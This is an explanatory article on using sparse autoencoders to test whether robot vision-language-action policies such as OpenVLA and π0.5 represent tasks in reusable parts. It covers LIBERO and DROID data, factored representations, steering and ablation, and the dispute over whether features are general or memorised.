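# Do sparse autoencoder features of agents split experience into parts that are reused across tasks?

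## Agents, residual streams and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units, called features. Interpretability researchers first used SAEs on language models, and they now also use them on agents, which are networks that choose actions, such as robot policies, maze solvers and language models that use tools. Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a can of soup in a basket and to put a bowl on a plate. Its network might represent "soup", "bowl" and "put in" as separate parts, which it could recombine when asked to put the bowl in the basket (roughly, a factored representation). It might instead have learned two complete routines that share nothing. The robot would do well on the two original tasks in either case, so its success on them doesn't show which it has learned. Examining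 SAE features is one way to investigate this.

### The tasks and the data

The soup and the bowl come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four suites each vary one thing. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but it must choose between two identical bowls by their location. LIBERO-Object varies the object, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed but varies what the robot should do with them. The remaining 100 tasks mix all three kinds of variation. Each goal is written as a logical formula, so "open the top drawer and put the bowl in it" becomes Open(drawer) and In(bowl, drawer). Because the parts of each task are recorded, LIBERO is convenient for checking whether features correspond to them.

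DROID is messier and much more varied. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, collected 76,000 successful demonstrations (350 hours) on real robot arms, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. They report 86 tasks because they count distinct verbs. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, count distinct instructions and get 1,545 tasks from a sample of 2,000 episodes. A claim that a feature fires "across tasks" therefore means little unless we know how tasks were counted. The number of scenes matters too. The 40 LIBERO tasks that Swann and colleagues used share only about 20 visual environments, so a feature tied to one background could fire in ten tasks without tracking any object or action.

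### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open VLA with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. At each time step, the policy receives one image and the instruction. Two vision encoders each divide the image into a grid of patches and produce one vector per patch; *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the number of patches as 256. The model joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network maps the result into the space where a language model, Llama 2, keeps its word vectors. Llama 2 processes the patches and the instruction's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as one sequence. It then outputs seven action tokens, six for the change in the gripper's position and orientation and one for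 opening or closing it. Each action token stands for one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of that movement in the training data. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that the policy uses a history of length one. OpenVLA therefore has no record of having just grasped the soup and must infer the stage of the task from the current image at each step.

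The other policy that recurs is π0.5. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, at the company Physical Intelligence, gave it several cameras and the positions of the robot's joints as inputs, and split its output in two. From the observation $o$ and the overall command $\ell$ ("put away the dishes") the model first produces a subtask $\hat\ell$ in words ("pick up the plate"). It then produces a chunk of upcoming movements $a$:

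$$\pi(a,\hat\ell \mid o,\ell)=\pi(a\mid o,\hat\ell)\,\pi(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)$$

A separate, smaller set of weights, the action expert, produces the movements by flow matching. It starts from random noise and adjusts it in ten steps towards a plausible movement. The command affects the movements only through the subtask, so π0.5 reuses some parts by design. The subtask "pick up the plate", for example, can be part of many chores. This doesn't show whether the network also reuses anything below the level of words. Swann and colleagues studied two public versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and one on DROID.

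### The residual stream and superposition

Llama 2 and both halves of π0.5 are transformers. In a transformer each token position carries one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out normalisation, a layer updates the vector $h_p$ at position $p$ in two moves:

$$h'_p = h_p + \mathrm{Attention}_p(h_1,\dots,h_N),\qquad h^{\text{next}}_p = h'_p + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_p)$$

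Attention brings in information from other positions, so the word "soup" can affect the positions where the model computes the action. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. The vector has 4,096 coordinates in OpenVLA, 2,048 in the vision-language backbone of π0.5 and 1,024 in its action expert. Swann and colleagues record the vector after attention and the MLP have both added their outputs to it.

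*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tests whether single coordinates track specific facts, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl. To pass, a coordinate had to match a listed fact at least 90 percent of the time it was active, and to do so again on episodes kept out of the search. No coordinate passed in OpenVLA. Some passed in the action experts of π0.5 and a third policy, LingBot-VLA, especially for the direction of the coming movement. Single coordinates can therefore have a plain meaning, but mostly in parts of the model close to the output.

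The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents them as the basis of its work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, a fixed pattern spread over many coordinates. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network uses more such directions than it has coordinates, by making them almost perpendicular instead of exactly so. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of around 1/64, so the space can hold far more directions that overlap only slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the concepts are present at once. Training an SAE relies on both hypotheses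 and does not test them.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to find those directions from recorded vectors alone, without labels. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a set of $m$ features, the encoder computes one number per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,v_i$$

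ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

The first term grows as reconstruction gets worse. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with feature activity, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features on. Templeton and colleagues point out that without the factor $\lVert v_i\rVert$, the SAE could make $f_i$ tiny and $v_i$ long, which would reduce the penalty to almost nothing without changing the reconstruction. A feature's activation is therefore the product $f_i(x)\lVert v_i\rVert$, and its direction is $v_i$ scaled to length one. The directions together make up the dictionary. People or a matching rule assign names such as "gripper closing" afterwards.

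Four variants are common, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the version above; the number of active features varies from vector to vector.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each vector and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the $k\times B$ largest outputs over a batch of $B$ vectors, so that some vectors get more than $k$ features and others fewer.
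- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets outputs below it to zero and passes larger ones unchanged.

An example with two coordinates and three directions shows how a sparse autoencoder encodes and reconstructs an activation. The directions are $u_1=(1,0)$ for soup in view, $u_2=(0,1)$ for bowl in view and $u_3=(-0.6,-0.8)$ for gripper closed. The same three vectors are the encoder weights, and all biases are zero. The activation $(-1.2,-1.6)$ has two non-zero coordinates, neither of which means anything alone. Its dot products with the three directions are $-1.2$, $-1.6$ and $2$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is $(0,0,2)$, which means gripper closed with strength 2. The reconstruction $2u_3$ equals the activation exactly.

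Now suppose the soup is in view while the gripper is closed. The activation is $u_1+u_3=(0.4,-0.8)$, and the right code would be $(1,0,1)$. The encoder gives $(0.4,0,0.4)$ because the two directions partly cancel. The reconstruction is $(0.16,-0.32)$, and the squared error is 0.288, or 36 percent of the vector's squared length. Changing the encoder weights to $(1,-0.75)$ for the first feature and $(0,-1.25)$ for the third gives exactly $(1,0,1)$. But when the soup and bowl are in view together, the activation is $(1,1)$, and the new weights give the soup feature an activation of 0.25, where the old weights gave the correct 1. No encoder of this form gives the right code for both pairs and the single cases, and training will best fit the pairs that occur most often in the data.

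SAEs for robots differ in ways that affect what they can find. Swann and colleagues used TopK, with 100 active features on the π0.5 backbone, and a dictionary of 2,048 features, no larger than the vector's width. In superposition, a vector represents more concepts than it has coordinates, and a dictionary that size cannot give each concept a separate direction. They chose it because larger dictionaries were about as easy to interpret but filled up with features that never fired. They also averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector, partly because storing every token for one layer over 2,000 DROID episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. Ahmed and colleagues used the ReLU version with four times as many features as coordinates. They encoded every token separately, which keeps a feature active at the soup's image patch distinct from one active where the policy forms its next movement.

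### Measuring the fit

Variance explained is the share of the variation among activation vectors that the reconstruction captures, with $\bar x$ as their average:

$$1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

The share of variance an SAE explains is meaningful only alongside the number of active features per vector, often written L0, because an SAE can reconstruct vectors more accurately by activating more features. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65 percent explained with fewer than 300 features active. On one LIBERO suite, the OpenVLA dictionary of Ahmed and colleagues has about 50 of its 16,384 features active at a time and explains 80.5 percent on the frames used for fitting, against 77.7 percent from starting positions not used for fitting. For π0.5 in LIBERO, the penalty that came nearest to 50 active features reconstructed the vectors worse than guessing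 their average at four of the six places Ahmed and colleagues tried, so they had to loosen it.

Subtracting the average matters because, on the physical robot, every π0.5 vector contained the same fixed offset, which made up 88 to 95 percent of its length. An SAE that rebuilt only this offset would reproduce most of each vector but carry no information about the task. Even a high score shows only that the directions rebuild the vectors well. The network could still compute with quite different parts.

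A dead feature is one that never fires over some long stretch of data. Templeton and colleagues used a stretch of ten million tokens and found that roughly 2 percent of features were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35 percent at four million and 65 percent at 34 million. Swann and colleagues call a feature dead after 500 training steps without activity, and add a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. A dictionary can therefore use far fewer directions than its size suggests.

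### Steering and ablation

That a feature fires when the gripper closes does not establish that the policy closes the gripper because of it. To find out, researchers change the feature while the policy runs. Steering sets or adds activation. Swann and colleagues add a multiple of the feature's direction, $x\to x+\alpha u_i$, at every token position. Ahmed and colleagues instead clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a constant $c$. If $a_i(x)$ is its current activation, one can write the clamp as

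$$x\to x+(c-a_i(x))\,u_i$$

They set $c$ to 1.5 times the highest value the feature reached during fitting, which is outside the feature's recorded range. A clear effect at that strength shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the direction does so when the policy runs normally.

Overlap between feature directions makes an intervention's effects harder to interpret. In the two-coordinate example, adding $2u_3$ to close the gripper when soup is in view moves the state from $(1,0)$ to $(-0.2,-1.6)$. The encoder then no longer detects soup, although the intervention was aimed only at the gripper feature. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compare each clamp with other live features clamped at the same multiple and with random directions of equal length. An effect that these controls also produce gives no information about the feature in question.

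Ablation removes the feature's contribution, $x\to x-a_i(x)\,u_i$, which is the clamp with $c=0$. If the behaviour disappears, the policy was relying on that direction, but if it survives, other features may carry the same information, so a null result is hard to interpret. Subtracting the contribution from the original vector leaves everything else in place, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. Feeding the network the reconstruction $\hat x$ minus one feature also discards that uncaptured part, and with a fifth of the variance unexplained, the robot may fail for reasons unrelated to the ablated feature.

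## What it means for a representation to be factored

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the difference between recombinable parts and complete routines for networks that predict sequences. The definition applies to the residual stream itself, so one can ask whether a network is factored before training an SAE on it.

### The predictive vector

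Suppose a process with $d$ hidden states emits a sequence of tokens. To predict the next tokens as well as possible, an observer doesn't need the whole sequence so far, only what it reveals about the future. Shai and colleagues call the vector that holds this information the predictive vector. In the simplest case it is a list of $d$ probabilities, one for each state that the process might now be in. Let $\eta_0$ hold the starting probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token $x$. After the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_\ell$ the predictive vector is

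$$\eta=\frac{\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_\ell)}}{\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_\ell)}\,\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. That constraint leaves $d-1$ dimensions in which the vector can vary. Two contexts with the same predictive vector give the same predictions about all later tokens. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already reported that a linear map from a small transformer's final activations recovers these vectors, including the fractal pattern they form across contexts.

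### Joint and factored representations

Suppose the hidden state consists of two factors, an object (soup, bowl or cup) and a destination (basket, plate or drawer). An observer reading a log of the robot's episode assigns a probability of 0.5 to soup, 0.3 to bowl and 0.2 to cup, and 0.6 to basket, 0.4 to plate and 0 to drawer.

A joint representation stores one probability for each of the nine pairs. They sum to one, which leaves 8 dimensions. A factored representation stores the two lists separately, in perpendicular subspaces, and needs 2 + 2 = 4. If the observer's uncertainty about the object is independent of the uncertainty about the destination, each pair's probability is a product, such as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for soup and basket. Adding up the three pairs that contain soup gives back 0.5. The two representations then hold the same information. For $N$ factors with $d_1,\dots,d_N$ states,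 the joint vector is a tensor product (all the products of their entries) and the factored vector is a direct sum (the lists side by side):

$$\eta_{\text{joint}}=\eta_1\otimes\cdots\otimes\eta_N,\qquad D_{\text{joint}}=\prod_{n} d_n-1$$

$$\eta_{\text{factored}}=\eta_1\oplus\cdots\oplus\eta_N,\qquad D_{\text{factored}}=\sum_{n}(d_n-1)$$

The activations still show whether a representation is joint or factored. The nine products depend on only four free numbers, but the surface they form curves through all eight dimensions of the joint space. Counting the linear dimensions of the activations therefore gives 8 for a joint representation and 4 for a factored one.

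The factored representation loses information when the uncertainties are linked. Suppose the observer learns that the robot will either put the soup in the basket or put the bowl on the plate, with equal probability. A joint representation gives 0.5 to each of these object-place pairs and zero to the other seven. A factored one gives 0.5 each to soup, bowl, basket and plate, which implies a probability of 0.25 that the soup goes on the plate. The observer knows this won't happen, but separate lists for objects and places can't record that.

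Shai and colleagues give the condition under which such links never arise. The factors are conditionally independent if the matrix for every token splits into one matrix per factor:

$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_N^{(x)}$$

An observer who has seen the token can then update each factor's probabilities without using the others, and beliefs that start out independent stay independent. This requirement is weaker than full independence, because the choice of destination may depend on an object just named in the log, though not on one the reader has to guess.

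### Five hidden factors

To find out which representation training produces, Shai and colleagues combined five small processes, each with a three-dimensional predictive space. Three of them, called Mess3 processes, have three hidden states and emit one of three symbols at each step. The other two, called Bloch Walks, emit one of four symbols. No finite set of hidden states reproduces a Bloch Walk exactly, but three numbers are enough to predict it. The five symbols emitted at one step can combine in $3^3\times 4^2=432$ ways, and the researchers gave each combination its own token. The network receives "token 347", for example, with no sign that it stands for five separate symbols. A joint representation of the combined process varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, and a factored one varies in $5\times 2=10$.

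They trained small GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next token. The main models had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions, and they processed sequences of eight tokens. In the simplest runs, the five processes did not influence one another. Linear regression from the residual stream after the last layer recovered the predictive vectors of all five. Capturing 95 percent of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. An ideal factored representation needs 10 dimensions, and an ideal joint one needs 135.

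The main transformers could not have formed the full joint representation, because it needs 135 dimensions and their vectors had only 120 coordinates. The runs with 480 coordinates are more informative because the full representation would have fitted easily. These runs also ended up close to the factored prediction, and using sequences of 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

A low dimension count doesn't show that each factor has its own subspace. Shai and colleagues tested this by varying one factor at a time, holding the symbols of the other four fixed, and recording the directions in which the activations moved. Before training, the five sets of directions largely coincided. After training, the five separate dimension counts added up to 14, while the count for all the recordings together was 12, so the subspaces still overlapped slightly. Even equal totals would show only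 that the subspaces have no direction in common, and two such subspaces can still meet at a narrow angle, so the researchers also measured the angles. For every pair of factors, the two leading directions became nearly perpendicular during training. The later directions did not, but they account for little of the variance.

The separation begins at the first step, where the network looks up a vector for each token. These vectors vary appreciably along about 12 dimensions, the number needed to record the five symbols separately (two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol one).

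Part of this result may come from the output layer. When the five processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's output layer works with logarithms of probabilities, which favors adding up one contribution per factor. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements just before that layer.

The second set of runs is less open to this explanation. The five processes formed a chain, with each one's behaviour depending on the symbols emitted by those before it. This made them dependent, but they were still conditionally independent because the token reveals all five symbols. The terms of the sum now involved several factors, but the activations still settled at 10 dimensions, and regression again recovered all five predictive vectors.

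### When the data do not quite factor

In the last set of runs, a noisy channel replaced each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$, which ranged from 0 to 0.5. Nothing marks the replaced tokens, but a token that fits badly with what earlier tokens implied about one factor is more likely to be noise, so it should count for less as evidence about the other four. The best predictor therefore has to track dependencies between the factors, which a factored representation cannot do.

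At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05, they stayed near the factored prediction. At 0.1 and above, they gradually spread into more dimensions as training went on, though even at 0.5 the final explained-variance curve resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one. Shai and colleagues take this as evidence for the factored world hypothesis, their proposal that transformers tend to organise their activations into a direct sum of small perpendicular subspaces, even where a larger representation would predict better.

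The noise runs support the hypothesis, but the early collapse could have another cause. When the noise is modest, separate beliefs about the five factors capture most of what can be predicted. The model could learn them first because they reduce the error fastest, even without any special tendency towards factored representations. This less easily explains why the representation at $\varepsilon=0.2$ is still nearly factored late in training, even though that makes its predictions somewhat less accurate.

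The tendency is weaker in other architectures. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, like the transformers, but one with 64 units needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, spread over more dimensions even at 32 units. All of them needed far fewer than the 135 dimensions of the joint prediction.

### From predicting sequences to acting

These small networks were trained on artificial sequences whose factors the researchers knew in advance. In these processes, each factor's predictive vector also corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next symbol, so the experiments don't test whether a network separately records information that matters only later. A robot that must pick up a bowl before carrying it to the plate has to keep track of such information throughout the episode.

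The networks also take no actions. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, came closer to studying agents by training transformers on sequences produced by agents that respond to one another. They found a separate subspace for the beliefs about each agent. They also proved that any pair of sequences can be written as an exchange between two agents, so a description in parts always exists. We therefore learn little from finding one unless it takes fewer dimensions than the joint description and the network uses it. Whether it takes fewer can depend on how much the observer sees, since the beliefs could stop factoring when Ehrlich and colleagues made the record of behaviour coarser.

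For an agent that acts, keeping the factors apart can also lead to worse decisions. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space*, measured the cost in a small artificial task. An agent receives noisy observations that depend on several hidden variables together, and it earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the value of one of them. Schwarcz compared an ideal observer that tracks the variables jointly with one that updates its belief about each variable separately. The difference between their beliefs about the rewarded variable is the factorization regret:

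$$\mathrm{FR}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B^{\text{joint}}\,\|\,B^{\text{separate}}\big)$$

It is zero with a single variable and grows as more variables interact. In a sizeable share of episodes, further evidence made the separate observer more confident in a wrong action. A fully trained recurrent network matched the joint observer, but a network in which only the readout was trainable did no better than the separate observer. If a robot must grip a soup can and a bowl in different ways, a good policy needs some information about combinations, so finding that information in the policy doesn't indicate a defect.

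Shai and colleagues did not use an SAE. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 256 features on a transformer that had learned the same kind of process, with five factors and 432 tokens. Single features did not correspond to factors. One fired near a corner of the belief space for all three Mess3 factors and near the centre for both Bloch Walks. A three-state factor takes two dimensions, so one feature could not represent it fully anyway. Levinson then grouped features whose directions lay in a common subspace. At the best of the settings tried, five groups matched the five factors one to one, but they explained between 31 and 89 percent of the variance in the predictive vectors, 61 percent on average. So SAE features can mix factors even when the process behind the data consists of separate parts.

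### Sparse does not mean factored

An SAE favours codes with few active features, but a sparse code need not consist of parts. Suppose a robot can perform four actions (grasp, push, lift, place) on five objects (soup, bowl, cup, plate, box). One dictionary has a feature for each combination, such as "grasp soup" or "push bowl", and represents each combination with a single active feature. Another has separate features for each action and each object, so it needs two active features to represent the same combination.

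| | Combination features | Part features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Active at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the dictionary active | 5 percent | 22 percent |
| Features needed for a sixth object | 4 more | 1 more |

The combination code is sparser by either measure, but it is unfactored. Its size grows with the product of the number of actions and the number of objects, and nothing in the code connects "grasp soup" with "grasp bowl". SAE training can favour such features even when the network adds an action vector to an object vector, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two.

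Being able to read "grasp" from a code also doesn't show that the code is factored. In the combination code, the sum of the five features that involve grasping is a perfect linear detector for it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes the same point about neurons that each respond to one pair of shape and colour. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to the activations, will detect "red" by combining the neurons for red shapes, but Olah sees no reason to credit the code with a feature for red.

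The combination code does depend on the parts, because action and object together determine which feature fires, but the rule is a table with 20 unrelated entries. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) defines a representation as compositional when it is expressive and can be described as a simple function of its parts. By that standard, compositionality comes in degrees, and a lookup table has very little of it.

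A combination code is also useful because, as Olah notes, a later neuron can pick out any set of combinations by adding their features. For example, the neuron could fire for "push bowl" and "lift cup" but not for "push cup" or "lift bowl". No weighted sum of the nine part features can separate those two sets with a threshold, because each part appears equally often in both. A network may therefore benefit from keeping both kinds of feature.

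### Four claims about reuse

Researchers who report that an agent "reuses" a feature may mean any of four things, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the feature is shared, meaning it fires in several tasks. This does not establish what the feature tracks. A "grasp soup" feature fires both when the robot puts soup in the basket and when it puts soup on the plate, but so would a feature tied to a background common to both tasks.

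A transferable feature has to keep its meaning and effect in a task that wasn't used to find it. If researchers name a feature using the basket tasks, it should fire on the same events in the plate task, and steering with it should change the behaviour in the same way. A feature that responds only to a few memorised episodes would fail this test. A "grasp soup" feature could still pass, because the plate task changes only the destination. To show that this feature combines grasping and soup, the new task has to pair grasping with a different object.

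That leads to the stronger claim that features combine predictably, including in held-out combinations. Suppose the data used to fit and name the features never include pushing the bowl. The combination dictionary then has 19 features and none for this case. The part dictionary has "push" and "bowl", and both should fire. In the simplest version, the activation for action $a$ and object $o$ is a sum:

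$$z_{a,o}\approx \mu+u_a+w_o$$

This condition is demanding because only eight independent vectors have to account for all 20: the average, three differences between actions and four between objects. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) turned the idea into a graded measure. The method infers a set of parts, composes them by an explicit rule and measures how closely the result approximates the real representation. The rule doesn't have to be addition, but it has to be fixed before the test. With a flexible enough rule, even the table of 20 entries would pass on the combinations used to fit it.

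*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect sums. It considers linear classifiers trained on some of the combinations of two-valued concepts. It proves that if the classifiers are right on all combinations, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set was used, then the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changing different concepts must move the representation in perpendicular directions. Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. The proof also covers only linear readouts, whereas the later layers of a robot policy are not linear.

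Real networks partly meet the condition. In the pretrained image models that Uselis and colleagues examined, sums of this kind explained about 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variance, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Models whose representations were closer to such a sum also did better on unseen combinations. An agent's representations will therefore probably fit only partly too. A poor fit may also come from the SAE, even if the network itself combines its parts well. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that SAEs fail on new combinations of concepts, and they attribute the failure mainly to the directions in the dictionary.

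The strongest claim is that the network itself computes with these parts. Activations could be sums of parts that later layers never use separately, for instance because those layers respond only to particular combinations. Dimension counts and regressions cannot rule this out, so the test has to be an intervention. In their transformers, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief in one agent's subspace with the belief about that agent that a different sequence would have produced, and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. They compared the network's next-token probabilities with those an ideal observer would give for the altered pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between no effect and a perfect match, and partial edits gave intermediate predictions.

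That is direct evidence of computing with parts, although the test didn't work for every process they tried. They could also use the known true beliefs to locate the subspaces, whereas an SAE has to find its directions without labels. The equivalent test on a robot policy would replace "soup" with "bowl" inside the network just before a push. If the policy computes with separate parts, the arm should push the bowl, even if no training episode showed that.

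## Whether features fire across tasks or only in remembered episodes

Researchers disagree about whether tasks share features in robot policies, which is the weakest of these claims. Swann and colleagues concluded that between 89 and 99.5 percent of the features they extracted from VLAs are memorised, meaning that they belong to particular training episodes, scenes or narrow versions of a task. They call the rest general. Ahmed and colleagues, who also studied π0.5 and OpenVLA, argue that this conclusion comes from how the dictionaries were built and labelled.

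### Sorting features into general and memorised

Swann and colleagues fed π0.5 the frames of 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, which cover 40 tasks, and of their 2,000 DROID episodes. For OpenVLA they used 428 demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. They trained a separate SAE for each layer they examined: four in the backbone of π0.5, four in its action expert and five in OpenVLA. Because they averaged all the tokens of a frame, each feature has a single activation per time step, which traces a curve over the episode. Four statistics summarise these curves:

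- Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature fires at least once.
- Onset count is how often the feature switches on during an episode. It switches on when its activation passes 0.1 and off when the activation returns to zero, so small flickers don't add to the count.
- Relative run length is the average duration of one burst of activity, as a fraction of the episode.
- Magnitude is the feature's highest activation in an episode.

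The last three are averages over the episodes in which the feature fires. General features typically fire in short bursts in many episodes, for instance at every grasp, while memorised features typically stay on through most of one episode, or of a few episodes with the same scene.

For each dataset, the researchers labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised by looking at when they fired and in which episodes. They then fitted a logistic regression to these 30 examples:

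$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{onsets}+\beta_2\,\text{coverage}+\beta_3\,\text{magnitude}+\beta_4\,\text{run length})$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability. The two datasets gave quite different weights:

| | $\beta_0$ | Onsets | Coverage | Magnitude | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | −4.20 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| DROID | −1.78 | 0.74 | 2.36 | 0.35 | −1.04 |

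Swann and colleagues tested the classifier by leaving out each labelled feature in turn and predicting its label from the others. It was right for all 30 LIBERO features and 29 of the 30 DROID features. This probably overstates its accuracy on the thousands of other features, because the labellers excluded ambiguous cases and consulted several of the statistics that the classifier uses. The researchers also say that features lie on a spectrum. One DROID feature fires most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office, and more weakly on chess boards elsewhere.

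### How many features were general

The classifier labelled very few features as general:

| Policy and data | Layers | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone layer 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 1.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | Four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone layer 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 5.1% |
| π0.5, DROID | Four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
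| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Layer 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 0.45% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 0.45% |

Memorised features are usually interpretable. In a random sample of 120 features, the researchers matched 95 to a recognisable event or visual state, but a feature that tracks only one kitchen scene also counts as interpretable.

The general features that Swann and colleagues describe in detail mostly track phases of manipulation. In LIBERO, one fires when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it has two onsets in tasks with one object and four in tasks with two. Another is active while the arm carries an object. A DROID feature switched on 16 times in an episode where the robot moved eight bottles. Another responds to pinch grasps of thin objects such as plate edges and towels, and about half as strongly to wider grasps. Steering with two of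 the LIBERO features changed the arm's behaviour roughly as their descriptions suggest.

The share of general features is about four times as high for DROID as for LIBERO. Swann and colleagues attribute this to DROID's size and variety, which is plausible, but they also used a different classifier for each dataset, which could account for some of the difference. For example, if a feature fires once in each of 60 percent of episodes, for a tenth of the episode's length, its probability of being general is 0.22 with the LIBERO weights and 0.57 with the DROID weights, ignoring magnitude.

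The paper identifies the OpenVLA policy as a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but it also describes the LIBERO-Goal recordings as matching the policy's fine-tuning data. If the policy was the Spatial version, the 0.45 percent figure describes its activity on tasks it was never fine-tuned for.

Swann and colleagues also compared π0.5 at different points in its fine-tuning on DROID. Coverage fell and run length rose as training went on, which suggests that the features became narrower. Both trends reversed with knowledge insulation, a training method that keeps the action expert's training signal from altering the vision-language backbone. But the classifier's output changed little, with a median probability of being general of 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 90,000 and 0.206 with knowledge insulation. The two π0.5 models in the table had also been trained with knowledge insulation,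 and most of their features were still classified as memorised.

### Naming features token by token

Ahmed and colleagues' alternative method, MIND, encodes each token separately, using one dictionary for all positions, so the position where a feature fires helps show what the feature means.

For OpenVLA, they recorded the policy's own attempts at three LIBERO suites, each with ten tasks and twenty starting states. They fitted a separate dictionary to each suite, using three to four million vectors from nine of its tasks and twelve of its starting states.

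MIND takes its names from a list of concepts fixed in advance, which the simulator can check at every frame. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the next movement, such as "gripper closing next". If $F$ is the set of vectors on which a feature fires and $X$ is the set on which a concept is true, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|X|}$$

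Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept holds, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. To qualify, a name needs a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings. Weak activations tend to be less specific, so the rule is applied at four thresholds for what counts as firing, from zero to 30 percent of the feature's highest recorded activation. If several names qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall.

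The researchers chose each feature's name using frames that they hadn't used to fit the dictionary, then tested it on other episodes without changing the name or threshold. The name had to reach the same minimum values in those episodes. The feature also had to fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one of them.

Depending on the dictionary, the names of 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features still applied at the eight remaining starting states. Names of both kinds also applied on the tenth task, which was not used to fit the dictionaries or name the features. Random directions, feed-forward neurons and a dictionary fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names that still applied. Chance or the robot's camera view alone therefore probably does not explain the named features.

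The tenth task was new to the SAE but probably not to the policy, since OpenVLA's released LIBERO versions are fine-tuned on whole suites. Tasks within a suite are also alike. In LIBERO-Spatial, the tenth task, like the others, is to put a bowl on a plate. If a feature's name still fits there, that shows the feature transfers to a new bowl location, which is a weaker result than transfer to a new object or action.

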